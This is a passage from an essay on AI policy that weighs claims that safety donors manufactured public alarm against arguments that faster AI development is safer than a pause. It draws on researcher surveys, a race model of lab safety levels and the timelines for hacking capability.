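Some of these charges fit the evidence better than others. The polls show that Americans and Chinese people disagree, but not that donations caused it, since the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Douglas reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. It once used one of its largest grants to secure a seat on OpenAI's board, which is a form of influence but does little to support the charge that it spread panic.

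The worry is also common among people whom these donors do not employ. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have more priority. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, and the survey does not show how much money is enough. But a majority like that is hard to explain as the result of a publicity campaign.

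The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote their own danger thresholds without democratic approval. The obvious remedy is for legislators to set the thresholds, which many safety advocates also want. Those advocates and the AI Now Institute would then disagree about which dangers deserve the strictest thresholds.

### The case that moving fast is safer

Delaying AI can also harm people. If a safety rule holds up a reactor and the utility burns coal instead, the pollution kills people the rule was meant to protect. If AI arrives two years later, patients may wait two more years for a treatment it would have found. Sacks said in 2026 that stopping progress in AI would be like halting the American economy, Fortune reported. That is an exaggeration, but data centres now account for so much investment that a sudden stop could well cause a recession.

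Speed may also reduce the danger from AI itself. The race model offers some support for this. When the teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that is 0.6 ahead chooses 0.6. So if the most careful company is in front, the world is better off when that company's lead grows.

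The same reasoning applies to defence against hackers. Britain's institute found that open-weight models match the best closed ones at hacking after four to seven months. During that time, defenders can use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses. If the leading American companies stopped for six months while everyone else carried on, defenders would lose most of that head start.

A pause could also create risks. Chip factories would keep running, so companies could make a much bigger jump when training resumed, and people would have less time to notice what had changed. Frequent small releases expose faults while models are still too weak to do much damage. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports Sacks's fear that pessimism will cause the United States to fall behind China.

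These arguments are strong against a single company or country stopping for a long time. They are much weaker against everyone slowing down together, because nobody would lose a lead and governments could limit the use of new chips as part of the agreement. The arguments also depend on the company in front using its lead for safety. In the model, it has no other use for its lead, but a real company can use it to win customers, raise money or start on the next AI model.

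Faster research can also shorten the lead it is supposed to protect. Suppose one company is ahead of another by an amount of research that takes six months. If AI makes both companies' research twice as fast, the lead shrinks to three months. The leader then has half as long to study its most dangerous model, and will get less safety research done unless that research has also become twice as fast.

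Khlaaf and Myers West reverse the argument about China. They think armed forces that rush to adopt poorly tested models give an enemy more ways to attack them. An army with slower and more reliable systems might have the advantage, much as the Navy would have been better off in the 1960s with a smaller number of warheads that worked.
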